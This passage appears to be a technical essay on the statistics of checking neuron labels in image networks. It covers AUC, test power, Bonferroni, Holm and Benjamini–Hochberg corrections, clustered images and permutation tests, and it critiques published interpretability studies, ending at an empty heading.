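Bootstrapping a confidence interval for the AUC requires the individual activations. If the AUC is close to 0.5, the published z can be used instead to get a rough interval. For "slope", the standard deviation of the AUC under the null hypothesis is about 0.05, so an approximate 95% interval runs from 0.50 to 0.70. The data are compatible with anything from almost no effect to a moderate one.

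### How many images a test needs

With 20 target and 500 non-target images, an observed AUC of about 0.61 is significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test. If the true AUC is 0.61, the label would pass only about half of such tests, because the observed value falls below the true one about half the time.

A test's power is the probability that it detects a real effect. With 20 target and 500 non-target images, the true AUC has to be about 0.66 for the test to have 80% power. With the same 500 non-targets, 80% power requires about 14 target images if the true AUC is 0.70, about 58 if it is 0.60, and about 350 if it is 0.55. These figures use the normal approximation and are rough for the smallest sets.

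Small sets also inflate the AUCs of labels that pass the significance test. With 20 targets, a label whose true AUC is 0.55 can pass only if chance raises its observed AUC to 0.61 or more. A researcher who reports AUCs only for significant labels will therefore overestimate those AUCs.

### Choosing labels by AUC

Researchers can also use the AUC to find a label. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) introduced INVERT, which joins the categories of an annotated dataset with AND, OR and NOT, and searches for the combination with the highest AUC. For networks trained on ImageNet, the categories were the 1,000 classes, with 50 validation images each, and 473 broader ones such as "truck".

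Narrow labels tend to have the highest AUC. For one neuron in the network ResNet18, the best combination of three categories was "recreational vehicle or trailer truck or garbage truck", which applied to 0.3% of the images and had an AUC of 0.96. When Bykov and colleagues required a label to cover at least 0.5% of the images, the best AUC fell to 0.92, and at 1% it fell to 0.82.

The AUC hardly drops when a label is too narrow. If a neuron responds to all pets and the label is "dog", cats count as non-targets and lower the AUC, but by almost nothing if they make up only 0.1% of a large pool. A label that is too broad, such as "animal", puts many images that don't activate the neuron among the targets, so its AUC drops sharply.

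Bykov and colleagues also use the Mann–Whitney test to give each label a p-value. In their example, a deliberately poor label has a p-value of 0.35, while all of INVERT's labels for the same neuron are below 0.005. That threshold is too lenient for a label that a search picked as the best on the same images, because among 1,000 classes unrelated to a neuron, about five would have p-values below 0.005 by chance. The best of those 1,000 would typically have an AUC of about 0.63, far below the AUCs of 0.82 to 0.96.

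The correct class is known for output neurons, and INVERT identified it for 73.2% of them in ResNet18, 82.2% in GoogleNet and 86.9% in DenseNet161. The label with the highest AUC is therefore usually the right one.

### What CoSy's scores showed

When Kopf and colleagues checked CoSy on output neurons, the average AUC for correct labels was so close to 1 in all four networks that it could hardly differ between them. The average MAD ranged from 6.46 in ResNet18 to 13.12 in ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, but part of this difference may come from how much the control activations vary in each network.

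Random labels had average MADs between −0.19 and 0.09, but their AUCs had a standard deviation of 0.21 to 0.23. Sampling error alone would produce a standard deviation of only about 0.04 with 50 generated pictures and a large control set. If the AUCs were roughly normally distributed, about a third of the random labels would have passed a one-sided Mann–Whitney test at the 5% level.

This happens because pictures of any single thing, such as a submarine, differ from an average photograph in colour, background and composition, and a neuron may respond to any of these. A wrong label can therefore have a real effect, which the test detects. It is better to compare a label's AUC with the range of AUCs that random labels produce for the same neuron than with 0.5.

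Kopf and colleagues then compared three labelling methods on hidden layers, using 50 neurons per network. MILAN generates free-form descriptions with a captioning model, while CLIP-Dissect and INVERT select from lists of concepts. Each cell shows the average AUC followed by the average MAD.

| Network and training data | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 0.61 / 0.69 | 0.93 / 3.85 | 0.93 / 3.23 |
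| ResNet50, ImageNet | 0.44 / −0.08 | 0.95 / 4.98 | 0.96 / 4.62 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.53 / 0.12 | 0.78 / 1.29 | 0.89 / 1.67 |
| DINO ViT-S/8, ImageNet | 0.59 / 0.37 | 0.95 / 4.59 | 0.73 / 2.70 |
| DenseNet161, Places365 | 0.56 / 0.44 | 0.82 / 2.52 | 0.85 / 2.21 |
| ResNet50, Places365 | 0.65 / 1.11 | 0.92 / 3.73 | 0.94 / 3.54 |

In the four convolutional networks (the ResNets and DenseNet161), INVERT scores at least as high as CLIP-Dissect on AUC but lower on MAD. Kopf and colleagues note that INVERT may have an advantage on AUC because it selects labels by that measure. The gaps are also small, and with 50 neurons, each method's average MAD in these networks has a standard error of about 0.2 to 0.4.

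### Scores in 2026

Researchers still use both measures. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) searches for a neuron's label over several rounds. A language model proposes a label, an image generator produces five pictures of it, and the neuron's average activation on them becomes the label's score. The language model is then given the scores so far and proposes another label. This continues for ten rounds, followed by a final attempt at a broader summary. The search uses the plain average because it needs no control images and because the AUC often reaches its maximum, where it can't separate a good label from a better one.

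For the final evaluation, Zaigrajew and colleagues used CoSy's two scores and a third measure. They used SigLIP, a model that rates how well a text fits an image, to rate every image in a dataset against the label, then correlated those ratings with the neuron's activations. The table gives averages over six networks with 100 neurons each. DnD (Describe-and-Dissect) is a method that captions cropped images.

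| Measure | LINE | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT | DnD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| MAD | 3.71 | 2.74 | 1.81 | 2.06 |
| Correlation | 0.047 | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.041 |

LINE leads on all three, but a software bug affected DnD's results on two of the six networks. On both networks trained on Places365, DnD had a higher correlation than LINE.

If the table's scale factor of one tenth has its usual meaning, the correlations are very low, partly because the concepts are rare. If a concept appears in one image in 1,000 and raises the activation by 3.71 standard deviations, even a perfect yes-or-no label would have a correlation of only about 0.12 with the activations. Most of the variation in activation comes from the other 999 images, and neither the AUC nor the MAD measures how well the label explains that variation. Zaigrajew and colleagues added the correlation partly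 because neither CoSy score passes all of Oikarinen and colleagues' sanity checks for such measures.

They also added the correlation because LINE and CoSy both use Stable Diffusion XL. If LINE picks a label because this generator's pictures of it happen to activate the neuron strongly, the label will score well again in CoSy's test. When Zaigrajew and colleagues ran LINE with a different generator, FLUX.1, its CoSy scores dropped but stayed above those of the other methods. The correlation, which uses no generated pictures, was about the same with either generator. Part of LINE's lead on the CoSy scores therefore comes from the shared generator.

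Scores for the same labelling method differ between papers, so one paper's scores are a poor baseline for another's. For the second-to-last layer of ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, INVERT's average AUC was 0.96 in the 2024 benchmark and 0.88 in the 2026 one, and its MAD was 4.62 in the first and 2.81 in the second. The standard errors of the AUC averages are about 0.01 and 0.015, so the choice of neurons is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The two teams probably ran INVERT with different settings.

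*Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues, 2026) applies similar scores to features instead of neurons. A feature is a direction in a layer's activations, found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild those activations from a few of many directions. The features come from the image-processing parts of Gemma 3 and InternVL3, two models that handle both images and text.

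To label a feature by steering, Ferrando and colleagues give the model a blank white image, add the feature to its internal activations and ask what it sees. The usual alternative is to show the model the five images that activate the feature most, and a third method combines the two. To test each label, they generate pictures from it with Stable Diffusion 3.5 and report the feature's average activation on them. They also use AUC to measure how well the feature's activation separates these pictures from an equal number of random ImageNet images. For the methods that use top-activating images, the results below are for versions that mark the active regions with a heat map.

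| Labelling method | Gemma 3: AUC | Gemma 3: average activation | InternVL3: AUC | InternVL3: average activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 0.675 | 0.324 | 0.655 | 0.141 |
| Top images | 0.791 | 0.364 | 0.775 | 0.183 |
| Both | 0.838 | 0.505 | 0.833 | 0.252 |

Within each model, the methods rank in the same order by average activation and by AUC, but average activation is misleading across models. Steering labels in Gemma 3 have a higher average activation (0.324) than the combined method's labels in InternVL3 (0.252), but a much lower AUC (0.675 against 0.833). An average without controls has no common scale, so it can be used to rank labels for one feature but not to compare networks.

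These AUCs may not be comparable with CoSy's either. Ferrando and colleagues describe collecting the activations for every feature and then computing the AUC, and their table presents every score except the AUC as a mean. This suggests that they computed a single AUC from the pooled images of all features, whereas CoSy computes an AUC for each neuron and averages them. With pooling, a target image for a feature with generally low activations can rank below a random image for a feature with generally high ones, even if both labels are perfect.

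## Correcting for many tests and related images

If a study tests 20 wrong labels at the 5% level, on average one will pass by chance. Neuroscientists demonstrated this problem in 2009 by putting a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showing it photographs of people in social situations. In the usual analysis, which tested many small regions of the brain one by one, some regions appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes the experiment and attributes the result to a missing correction for multiple tests. Dalal and colleagues also made no such correction for their 20 tests in 2023.

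### Two error rates

The family-wise error rate is the chance of at least one false positive in a family of tests. For 20 independent tests of useless labels at the 5% level, it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the significant results, with the share counted as zero when nothing is significant. Controlling it at 5% is less strict than controlling the family-wise error rate at 5%, which means that most studies have no false positives. If 100 labels pass with the false discovery rate controlled at 5%, about five may be wrong on average.

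Interpretability researchers have started to use the false discovery rate. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) looked for features of a small language model, Pythia-70M, that help tell positive film reviews from negative ones. He took the 512 most active of 32,768 features and gave each one a "knockoff", an artificial copy with the same correlations with the other features but no link to the reviews' sentiment. He then trained a classifier on both the originals and the copies and measured how much more weight each original received than its copy.

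A useless feature is as likely to lose to its copy as to beat it. The number of features that lose by some margin therefore estimates how many useless ones win by that margin. Enkhbayar set the margin so that the estimated share of false discoveries was at most 10%, and 129 features passed. His formula implies that at most 11 features lost by the same margin.

He is wrong to conclude that at most 10% of the 129 are false positives or that the other 75% of the 512 carry no signal. The 10% is an average over repeated studies, so any one list can have a higher share of false positives, and a feature that fails the test may still carry a weak signal. The copies also come from a normal distribution, which is a doubtful model for features that are zero on most sentences.

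### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, m. With 20 tests at the 5% level, a label passes only if its p-value is at most 0.05/20, or 0.0025.

Holm's procedure controls the same family-wise error rate but rejects at least as many null hypotheses:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, up to 0.05 for the largest.
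3. Stop at the first p-value above its limit. All the labels before it pass.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate:

1. Sort the p-values in the same way.
2. Give the p-value in position k the limit 0.05 × k/m.
3. Find the last p-value that is at or below its limit. That label and all the labels before it pass, even if some of them are above their own limits.

The next table applies the three procedures to the one-sided p-values from 2023. The p-value for neuron 36 comes from its z-score because the printed p-value is too small.

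| Position | Neuron and label | p | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 16 labels | 0.00003 or less | 0.0025 | 0.0025 to 0.0100 | 0.0025 to 0.0400 |
| 17 | 36, tap, crapper | 0.00017 | 0.0025 | 0.0125 | 0.0425 |
| 18 | 49, footboard, chain | 0.0049 | 0.0025 | 0.0167 | 0.0450 |
| 19 | 18, slope | 0.0209 | 0.0025 | 0.0250 | 0.0475 |
| 20 | 0, building | 0.0995 | 0.0025 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

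Without a correction, 19 labels pass. Bonferroni leaves 17, because "footboard, chain" and "slope" fail, while Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg both leave 19. "Slope" passes Holm's procedure only because so many other labels have tiny p-values. When the procedure reaches "slope", just two labels remain and the limit has risen to 0.025. If we double the p-values to make them two-sided, "slope" has about 0.042. It then fails Holm's procedure, which leaves 18 labels, but still passes Benjamini–Hochberg.

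### Which tests belong to the family

A family should contain all the tests that could have produced the claim. If a researcher picked "crosswalk" and neuron 1 in advance and tested nothing else, the family is a single test. The claim that 19 of 20 labels passed needs a family of at least 20 tests.

The second-ranked and third-ranked labels bring the total to 47 tests. Nine of these repeat an earlier neuron-label pair with a different non-target pool. The label "slope" therefore has two p-values for neuron 18, 0.0209 and 0.0020, and reporting only the smaller one would mean choosing a test by its result.

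Screening by activation rate came before these tests and covered 50 labels for each of the three ranks, or 150 in all. The next table shows how many labels pass when the correction covers different families of tests. In the rows that include screening, each label dropped before testing counts as a test with a p-value of 1.

| Family | Tests | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
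| First-ranked labels | 20 | 17 | 19 | 19 |
| First-ranked labels, two-sided | 20 | 17 | 18 | 19 |
| All ranks | 47 | 42 | 46 | 46 |
| First-ranked labels, with screening | 50 | 17 | 17 | 18 |
| All ranks, with screening | 150 | 41 | 42 | 45 |

Going from 20 tests to 47 doesn't change the results of Holm's procedure, because nearly all the added tests are highly significant. Adding the 30 first-ranked labels that failed the screening does change them. The results for "slope" and "footboard, chain" depend on the choice of family of tests. Of the other 18 first-ranked labels, 17 pass in every family, and "building" fails in every one.

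### Why held-back images help

A study that tests its labels on new images only has to correct for the labels that passed screening. Suppose that a neuron fires on 75% of all images, whatever they show, and that 1,000 useless labels are each screened with 110 images. About 140 of them will reach the 80% cut-off by luck. This luck does not carry over to new images, so about seven of the 140 (5%) will pass a test at the 5% level unless the study corrects for 140 tests.

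If the researcher reuses the screening pictures to compare activation rates, about 50 of the original 1,000 labels will be significant by chance. These labels have the highest rates, so all of them are among the 140 that passed the screening, and more than a third of the tested labels would pass. A correction for 140 tests would be too weak, because the 140 were selected from 1,000.

Dalal and colleagues separated screening from testing in 2023, so treating the first-ranked labels as a family of 20 tests is defensible. The separation works only if the two sets of images are independent. If the same photograph appears in both sets, some of the advantage a label gained by chance in screening will recur in testing.

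In the error-margin study, Dalal and colleagues selected labels with 132 uncorrected tests and then tested the selected labels again on the same data.

### Reporting the best of several labels

If a researcher tries several labels on the held-back images and reports the best, a useless label is more likely to pass by chance. With independent tests at the 5% level, the chance that at least one label passes is 14% for three useless labels and 40% for ten.

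Choosing the best of several labels also inflates the effect size. With 35 target images, chance alone gives the AUC a standard deviation of about 0.05. If ten labels are equally good, the highest of their AUCs will on average be about 0.08 too high.

For neuron 0, "building" failed with a p-value of 0.0995 and "building, dome" passed with 0.0023. Someone who reports "building, dome" as the neuron's label should at least multiply its p-value by two, because two labels were tested, or by three if the third-ranked label would also have been a candidate. The corrected p-value is 0.005 or 0.007, so the label still passes if we consider only this neuron. It would fail a Bonferroni correction for the 47 tests.

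Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derive a limit on this kind of error for methods that choose the best label from a fixed list. Their argument uses the same idea as Bonferroni's. To be 95% sure that the scores of all labels on the list are close to their true values, one allows each label an error chance of 5% divided by the number of labels. For the AUC, the largest error with D images, of which a share s shows the concept, is then

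√[ln(2 × number of labels / 0.05) / (2 × s × (1 − s) × D)].

The ImageNet validation set has 50,000 images, 50 for each of 1,000 classes. For a set like this, the formula gives a worst-case error of 0.19 for a single label chosen in advance and 0.33 for the best of 1,000 labels. The error is usually smaller. If the neuron is unrelated to all 1,000 classes, the best AUC is typically about 0.63, an error of 0.13 from the chance value of 0.5. In the formula, the number of target images limits the precision, so rare concepts need many images in total. When s is 0.001, only one image in 1,000 is a target.

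Yan and colleagues assume that the images are independent draws from one population. Pictures from a search engine are not.

The safest remedy is to add a third set of images, so that the researcher screens the labels on one set, chooses among them on another, and estimates the chosen label's AUC on the last. If there are too few images for three sets, the correction for multiple tests should include every label that could have been reported.

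### Tests that share images

The 20 tests of 2023 are not independent, because they share most of their non-target images. For example, the pools for neurons 1 and 3 contain 666 and 673 images, 626 of which are in both. If some of the shared images activate many neurons strongly, all the tests become a little harder to pass.

Sharing non-target pictures between tests has little effect on the random error. When both groups come from the same distribution, the non-target pictures contribute only n1/(n1 + n2) of the variance of the AUC, which is about 7% for neuron 1. Shared targets matter more. Neurons 22 and 54 are both labeled "skyscraper", and their tests use the same 39 skyscraper pictures. An unusually clear set of skyscrapers would raise both neurons' AUCs, so the two results are not independent evidence.

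Bonferroni and Holm control the family-wise error rate under any kind of dependence. Benjamini–Hochberg is guaranteed to control the false discovery rate when the tests are independent or have some forms of positive dependence. For other kinds of dependence, Yoav Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli's stricter version divides every limit by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, where m is the number of tests. With 20 tests, the sum is 3.6, so the limit for "slope" falls from 0.0475 to 0.013, and 18 labels pass.

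### Images from one search

None of these corrections deals with dependence among the images within one test, which is probably the more serious problem. The Mann–Whitney formula treats 47 crosswalk photographs as 47 independent samples of the concept. But they all came from one search for "cross_walk", and two results of the same search probably resemble each other more than two crosswalk photographs chosen at random.

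Survey statisticians describe the loss with the design effect. If the images come in clusters of m, and ρ is the correlation between the activations of two images from the same cluster, then

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

effective number of images = actual number / design effect.

At ρ = 0, images from the same search are no more alike than images from different searches. At ρ = 1, all images from the same search give the same activation, so together they provide only as much information as one image. With one search per label, all 47 images form a single cluster. The z-score is divided by roughly the square root of the design effect, which gives the following values.

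| ρ | Design effect for 47 pictures | Effective number of pictures | z for "cross_walk" | z for "slope" (35 pictures) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 47 | −8.9 | −2.0 |
| 0.01 | 1.5 | 32 | −7.4 | −1.8 |
| 0.05 | 3.3 | 14 | −4.9 | −1.2 |
| 0.1 | 5.6 | 8 | −3.8 | −1.0 |
| 0.2 | 10.2 | 5 | −2.8 | −0.7 |

"Slope" is no longer significant once ρ exceeds about 0.015, even without a correction for the number of tests. "Cross_walk" remains significant under the Bonferroni correction until ρ reaches about 0.2. Downloading more pictures from the same search helps little, because the effective number of pictures cannot exceed 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.1, a thousand pictures are equivalent to fewer than ten independent ones.

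Which row of the table applies to the 2023 study is unknown, because estimating ρ requires at least two searches for the same concept and each label had only one.

A stricter analysis treats each search as one observation. The 20 confirmed labels come from 19 different searches, since "skyscraper" appears twice. Under the null hypothesis, the crosswalk pictures have a 1 in 19 chance (0.053) of activating neuron 1 more than the pictures from any of the other 18 searches, so even a perfect result would narrowly miss the 5% significance level. Including the pictures for the labels that failed the screening would bring the total to 46 searches and the smallest possible p-value to 0.022, which is low enough for one test but far too high for 20.

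There are several ways to reduce the problem:

- **Use several searches and sources.** "Zebra crossing", "pedestrian crossing at night" and the same words in other languages return different pictures, and so do photo-sharing sites and annotated datasets. At ρ = 0.1, 50 pictures from one search are worth about eight independent ones, while five pictures from each of ten searches are worth about 36.
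- **Remove duplicates before dividing the images.** Software can find resized or cropped copies by comparing compact fingerprints of the pictures. Doing this before the split also keeps copies from ending up in both the screening set and the test set.
- **Resample by source.** A bootstrap interval for the AUC normally draws single images. With several sources, the researcher draws whole sources instead, putting each back after drawing it, and uses all the images of each source drawn. The interval then reflects how much the result varies from one source to another. With fewer than about ten sources it tends to be too narrow, and with only one target source it leaves out the variation between target sources altogether.

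### Shuffled labels

Label shuffling measures the actual false-positive rate of the whole procedure, including the effects of related images. The researcher tests each neuron with the labels of other neurons and counts how many of these mismatched pairs pass.

For the 2023 study, this would mean testing 360 mismatched pairs, since each of the 20 neurons has 18 labels that belong only to other neurons. For neuron 1 and "night_table", the targets would be the pictures of night tables, and the non-targets would be the pictures for the remaining labels. The crosswalk pictures are better left out of the non-targets, since a strong response to crosswalks would push the night tables down the ranking. The screening rule, the test and the correction would stay the same as for the real labels.

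If the procedure works as intended, about 5% of unrelated pairs should pass an uncorrected test at the 5% level. The true rate is probably much higher, since about a third of the random labels in CoSy would have passed. At that rate, about 120 of the 360 mismatched pairs would pass. A pass rate of 19 in 20 for the real labels would still be much higher, but a pass by any single label would be weak evidence for that label.

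Some mismatched pairs should pass because their labels are related. A crosswalk neuron, for example, may well respond to "road" or "central_reservation". A report should therefore give separate counts for related and unrelated labels, with the pairs sorted into these groups before anyone sees the results. It should also give the rank of each neuron's own label among all the labels. The published tables don't contain the activations needed to do this for the 2023 study.

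### The maximum-statistic test

Bonferroni's correction prepares for the worst kind of dependence and is therefore stricter than necessary when the tests overlap. A permutation test based on the largest z-score measures the overlap directly:

1. Put all the test images in one list. For each image, keep the activations of all the neurons together.
2. Calculate the z-score for every combination of neuron and label in the family, with the tie correction, so that positive values favour the label.
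3. Shuffle the labels among the images. Each label keeps its number of images, and each image keeps its activations.
4. Recalculate all the z-scores and write down only the largest.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, for example 9,999.
6. For each real z-score, count the shuffles whose largest z-score is at least as high. Add one and divide by the number of shuffles plus one. The result is a p-value that already includes the correction.

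With 20 independent tests, the largest z-score exceeds 2.80 in 5% of the shuffles, so the limit is 2.80, close to Bonferroni's 2.81. If the 20 tests were copies of one test, the limit would be 1.64. In real studies, the limit falls between these two values. "Footboard, chain", with a z-score of 2.58 in the predicted direction, would pass only if the overlap made the 20 tests equivalent to at most about ten independent ones.

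The same test also corrects for choosing among several labels. The researcher includes every candidate label for a neuron in step 2, so the largest z-score in each shuffle shows how high the best label scores by chance.

Shuffling individual images assumes that they are independent, so this test has the same weakness as the Mann–Whitney test if all the images of a concept come from one search. If each label has several searches, the researcher can shuffle whole searches instead.

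### Random and half-trained networks

Correcting for multiple tests removes false positives that arise by chance. It does not help when an effect is real but unrelated to what the network learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* demonstrates the difference with randomized language models.

The easy case uses a BERT language model with random weights. Across 300 film reviews, some of its activation patterns correlate with whether a review is positive, at an uncorrected p < 0.05. According to the paper, these weak correlations are unlikely to survive a Bonferroni or Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

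The harder cases compare a trained model with 100 versions of it that have random weights. The test statistic is the accuracy of a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property of the text from one layer's activations. The p-value is (k + 1)/101, where k is the number of random-weight models whose probe accuracy is at least as high as the trained model's.

Probes on every layer of the trained BERT predicted the sentiment of 1,000 reviews clearly better than random guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the randomized versions. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only probes on the middle layers significantly beat those on the randomized versions. Much of the information about parts of speech is already present in the words that enter the network, and a random network passes some of it on.

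The last experiment predicts the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m. The word representations at the input already explain about 45% of the variation, and this drops to about 38% after layers with random weights. The final layers of the trained model beat this random baseline by about 25 standard deviations, so here training did improve the predictions.

The paper notes that as few as 20 randomized networks can give a p-value below 0.05. This is true for a single test, but a Bonferroni correction for 20 labels lowers the threshold to 0.0025, which requires at least 399 randomized networks.

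The equivalent control for neuron labels would replace the dense layer's weights with random ones and repeat the whole procedure, from the search for labels to the rank test. Each neuron would then be an arbitrary mixture of the previous layer's outputs. Many such mixtures probably respond more to streets than to kitchens, so some labels would pass the test. This control would show whether the trained neurons match their labels better than arbitrary mixtures do.

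Dalal and colleagues unintentionally reported something close to such a comparison. The appendix to their 2023 paper includes early results from a ResNet50V2 that they had not fully trained and that classified scenes poorly. They used looser rules, with lists of 10 or 20 concepts as labels and a stated threshold of half the maximum activation. By the 80% rule, 19 of the 54 active neurons would have had confirmed labels, compared with 20 of 50 in the properly trained network.

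Dalal and colleagues also varied the activation cut-offs for choosing the images that suggest the labels, using lists of 50 concepts. The same 19 neurons passed in all four versions, which they took as a sign that the cut-offs matter little. It could also mean that these neurons fired on almost any picture, since most of their target rates were above 98%. The appendix gives no non-target rates for this network, so readers can't check this, and Dalal and colleagues advise caution with these results. But if a screening rule confirms about as many labels in a poorly trained network as in a good one, passing it is weak evidence of what either network has learned.

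## Comparing labelling methods by their test results

Running the same test on labels from several methods can also show which method labels neurons best. Dalal and colleagues compared methods this way in 2024 on the 64 neurons of their ADE20K network and concluded that concept induction did better than CLIP-Dissect and GPT-4. Their tables support this only if a label shared by several neurons is counted once. If it is counted once for each neuron, GPT-4 does best.

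### How each method proposed its labels

Concept induction and GPT-4 both worked from the objects that annotators had recorded for each image, but GPT-4's negative set had only one image per class. The researchers asked GPT-4 for the top three "classes of objects or general scenario" that set the positive images apart, and kept one. CLIP-Dissect needed no annotations. It used CLIP to measure how well each of 20,000 common English words fits each test image, and chose the word whose fit across the images best matched the neuron's activations.

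The labels differ in breadth. Of GPT-4's 27 confirmed labels, 22 name one of the ten scene classes that the network learned to tell apart, such as "Bathroom" or "Street Scene", as do seven of CLIP-Dissect's eight. Concept induction mostly names objects, because the annotations list objects. The 64 neurons sit close to the network's output, so many of them should respond differently to different scene classes, which makes a scene name a fairly safe guess.

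### Pass rates and pass counts

| | Concept induction | CLIP-Dissect | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons with a label to screen | 50 | 48 | 50 |
| Confirmed labels | 20 | 8 | 27 |
| Null hypotheses rejected | 19 | 8 | 25 |
| Rejected, as a share of labels tested | 95% | 100% | 93% |
| Rejected, as a share of neurons screened | 38% | 17% | 50% |
| Distinct labels with a rejection, as published | 19 | 5 | 12 |
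| Distinct labels with a rejection, recounted | 18 | 5 | 14 |

GPT-4's 25 rejections would be 26 without the probable misprint in the p-value for neuron 31.

The share of tested labels that pass is a poor measure of a method, because only confirmed labels reach the test. All of CLIP-Dissect's tested labels passed, but 40 of its 48 labels had already failed the screening. The success rate among all screened neurons is more informative. GPT-4 has the highest, but its lead over concept induction is not conclusive. Eleven neurons have a confirmed label only from GPT-4, and four only from concept induction. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 12% of the time.

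The published counts of distinct confirmed labels contain two errors. The count of 19 for concept induction includes "building", which failed the test, so it should be 18. The count of 12 for GPT-4 should be 14, because both of its failed labels, "Living Room" and "Urban Street Scene", passed for other neurons. The discussion section of the 2026 journal article by Dalal and colleagues gives the correct figures of 18, 5 and 14, but the results section still has 19, 5 and 12.

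### Whether repeated labels should count once

Repeated labels should be counted separately if the question is how many neurons have a label that holds up. Several neurons may well respond to bathrooms, and a method that labels all of them "bathroom" has made no mistake. If the question is how many different concepts a method finds in the layer, each label should be counted once. But using different words for similar things raises this second count. GPT-4's 14 labels include both "Kitchen" and "Kitchen Scene", and concept induction's 18 include both "road" and "road, car".

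In one comparison, Dalal and colleagues count neurons for concept induction but distinct labels for GPT-4 and CLIP-Dissect. They report that concept induction has 14 labels with a target activation rate of at least 90%, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and four for CLIP-Dissect. The 14 includes "skyscraper" twice. Counting neurons for all three methods gives 14 for concept induction, 19 for GPT-4 and five for CLIP-Dissect, which puts GPT-4 ahead of concept induction.

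### Including the labels that failed screening

The screening tables give target and non-target activation rates for every label, so a reader can compare the methods without using the 80% cut-off. The next table is calculated from those rates.

| | Concept induction | CLIP-Dissect | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average target rate minus non-target rate | 18.6 points | −6.0 points | 32.9 points |
| Neurons that fired less often on target images | 11 of 50 | 31 of 48 | 4 of 50 |

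GPT-4's label has the larger gap for 38 of the 50 neurons. This is strong evidence against the conclusion that concept induction did best, although the non-target pools differ between methods and GPT-4's labels are broader.

CLIP-Dissect's average is no better than random labels would produce. Some of its labels describe pictures that the neuron rarely responds to. Neuron 48, for example, fired on every road picture in the concept induction test, but CLIP-Dissect labelled it "bedroom", and only 9% of bedroom pictures activated it. CLIP-Dissect did far better in the CoSy benchmark, with average AUCs of 0.78 to 0.95. This run may therefore have contained an error, such as labels matched to the wrong neuron numbers, though the tables don't show whether it did.

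Methods can also disagree on a neuron's label even when they all score high. For neuron 18, "slope", "dining" and "Outdoor Scenery" all passed both the screening and the rank test.

### Why the z-scores are not comparable

Dalal and colleagues tested each method's labels against pictures retrieved for that method's other labels, so a method with many similar labels faces a harder test than one with varied labels. Neuron 49 shows how much the comparison pictures can matter, because CLIP-Dissect and GPT-4 both labelled it "bedroom" but were tested against different pictures.

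| Neuron 49 | CLIP-Dissect, "bedroom" | GPT-4, "Bedroom" |
|---|---|---|
| Target pictures | 40 | 42 |
| Target activation rate | 97.5% | 95.2% |
| Non-target activation rate | 55.8% | 35.0% |
| z-score (size only) | 6.05 | 10.31 |

The bedroom pictures activated the neuron about equally often in both tests, but the z-scores differed greatly. CLIP-Dissect had only four other confirmed labels, including "dresser", and many pictures of dressers probably show bedrooms.

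The z-scores also follow different formulas, because those for concept induction leave out the tie correction and those for GPT-4 must include it. For neuron 23 and "Street Scene", GPT-4's label, 42 target pictures gave a z of −10.83. The neuron fired for 85.7% of target pictures and 20.7% of non-target pictures, so the AUC cannot exceed about 0.91, even if every target picture that fired the neuron activated it more strongly than every non-target picture. Without the correction, the absolute value of z could be at most 9.3, however many non-target pictures were used. The correction increases it by about a third for this neuron.

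### Reading concepts from the whole layer

Dalal and colleagues also tested whether the layer as a whole carries information about each proposed concept. For every concept, they trained a classifier called a support vector machine to tell images with the concept from images without it, using only the layer's 64 activations as input. They trained on 80% of the images and measured accuracy on the rest, once with a linear boundary and once with a curved one. The published accuracies are consistent with test sets containing equal numbers of both kinds of image, in which case guessing would score 50%.

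Joint labels were also split into their parts, which gave concept induction 69 concepts. The last column of the table is explained below.

| Method | Concepts | Mean accuracy, linear | Mean accuracy, curved | Best third, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept induction | 69 | 0.915 | 0.915 | 0.960 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 22 | 0.916 | 0.926 | 0.956 |
| GPT-4 | 21 | 0.876 | 0.889 | 0.959 |

Concept induction and CLIP-Dissect perform almost equally with a linear boundary. Dalal and colleagues argue that having more concepts puts concept induction at a disadvantage, so they also average only its best 22. This raises its mean to 0.960. But having more concepts does not in itself lower a mean, and averaging only the best third of any list raises it. The best seven concepts average 0.956 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.959 for GPT-4, so the advantage disappears when all three methods get the same treatment.

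GPT-4's lower overall mean comes partly from vague labels such as "Indoor Home Setting" (0.67) and "Outdoor Urban Scene" (0.73). Dalal and colleagues compared the accuracies with six Mann–Whitney tests, two of which were significant: concept induction beat GPT-4 with a linear boundary (p = 0.031), and CLIP-Dissect beat GPT-4 with a curved one (p = 0.049). Neither result remains significant after correcting for six tests.

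High classifier accuracy is not evidence that any single neuron's label is correct. CLIP-Dissect labelled neuron 31 "mississauga", after a Canadian city. Pictures of Mississauga activated the neuron less often than other pictures did (30% against 57%), yet the linear classifier recognised them with 93% accuracy. No pictures for "paper_towels, jar" activated neuron 60, but the classifiers for paper towels and jars scored 0.92 and 0.97. A classifier can combine 64 activations, so it can probably recognise almost any distinctive group of pictures, whichever method proposed the concept.

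### A human comparison in the 2026 article

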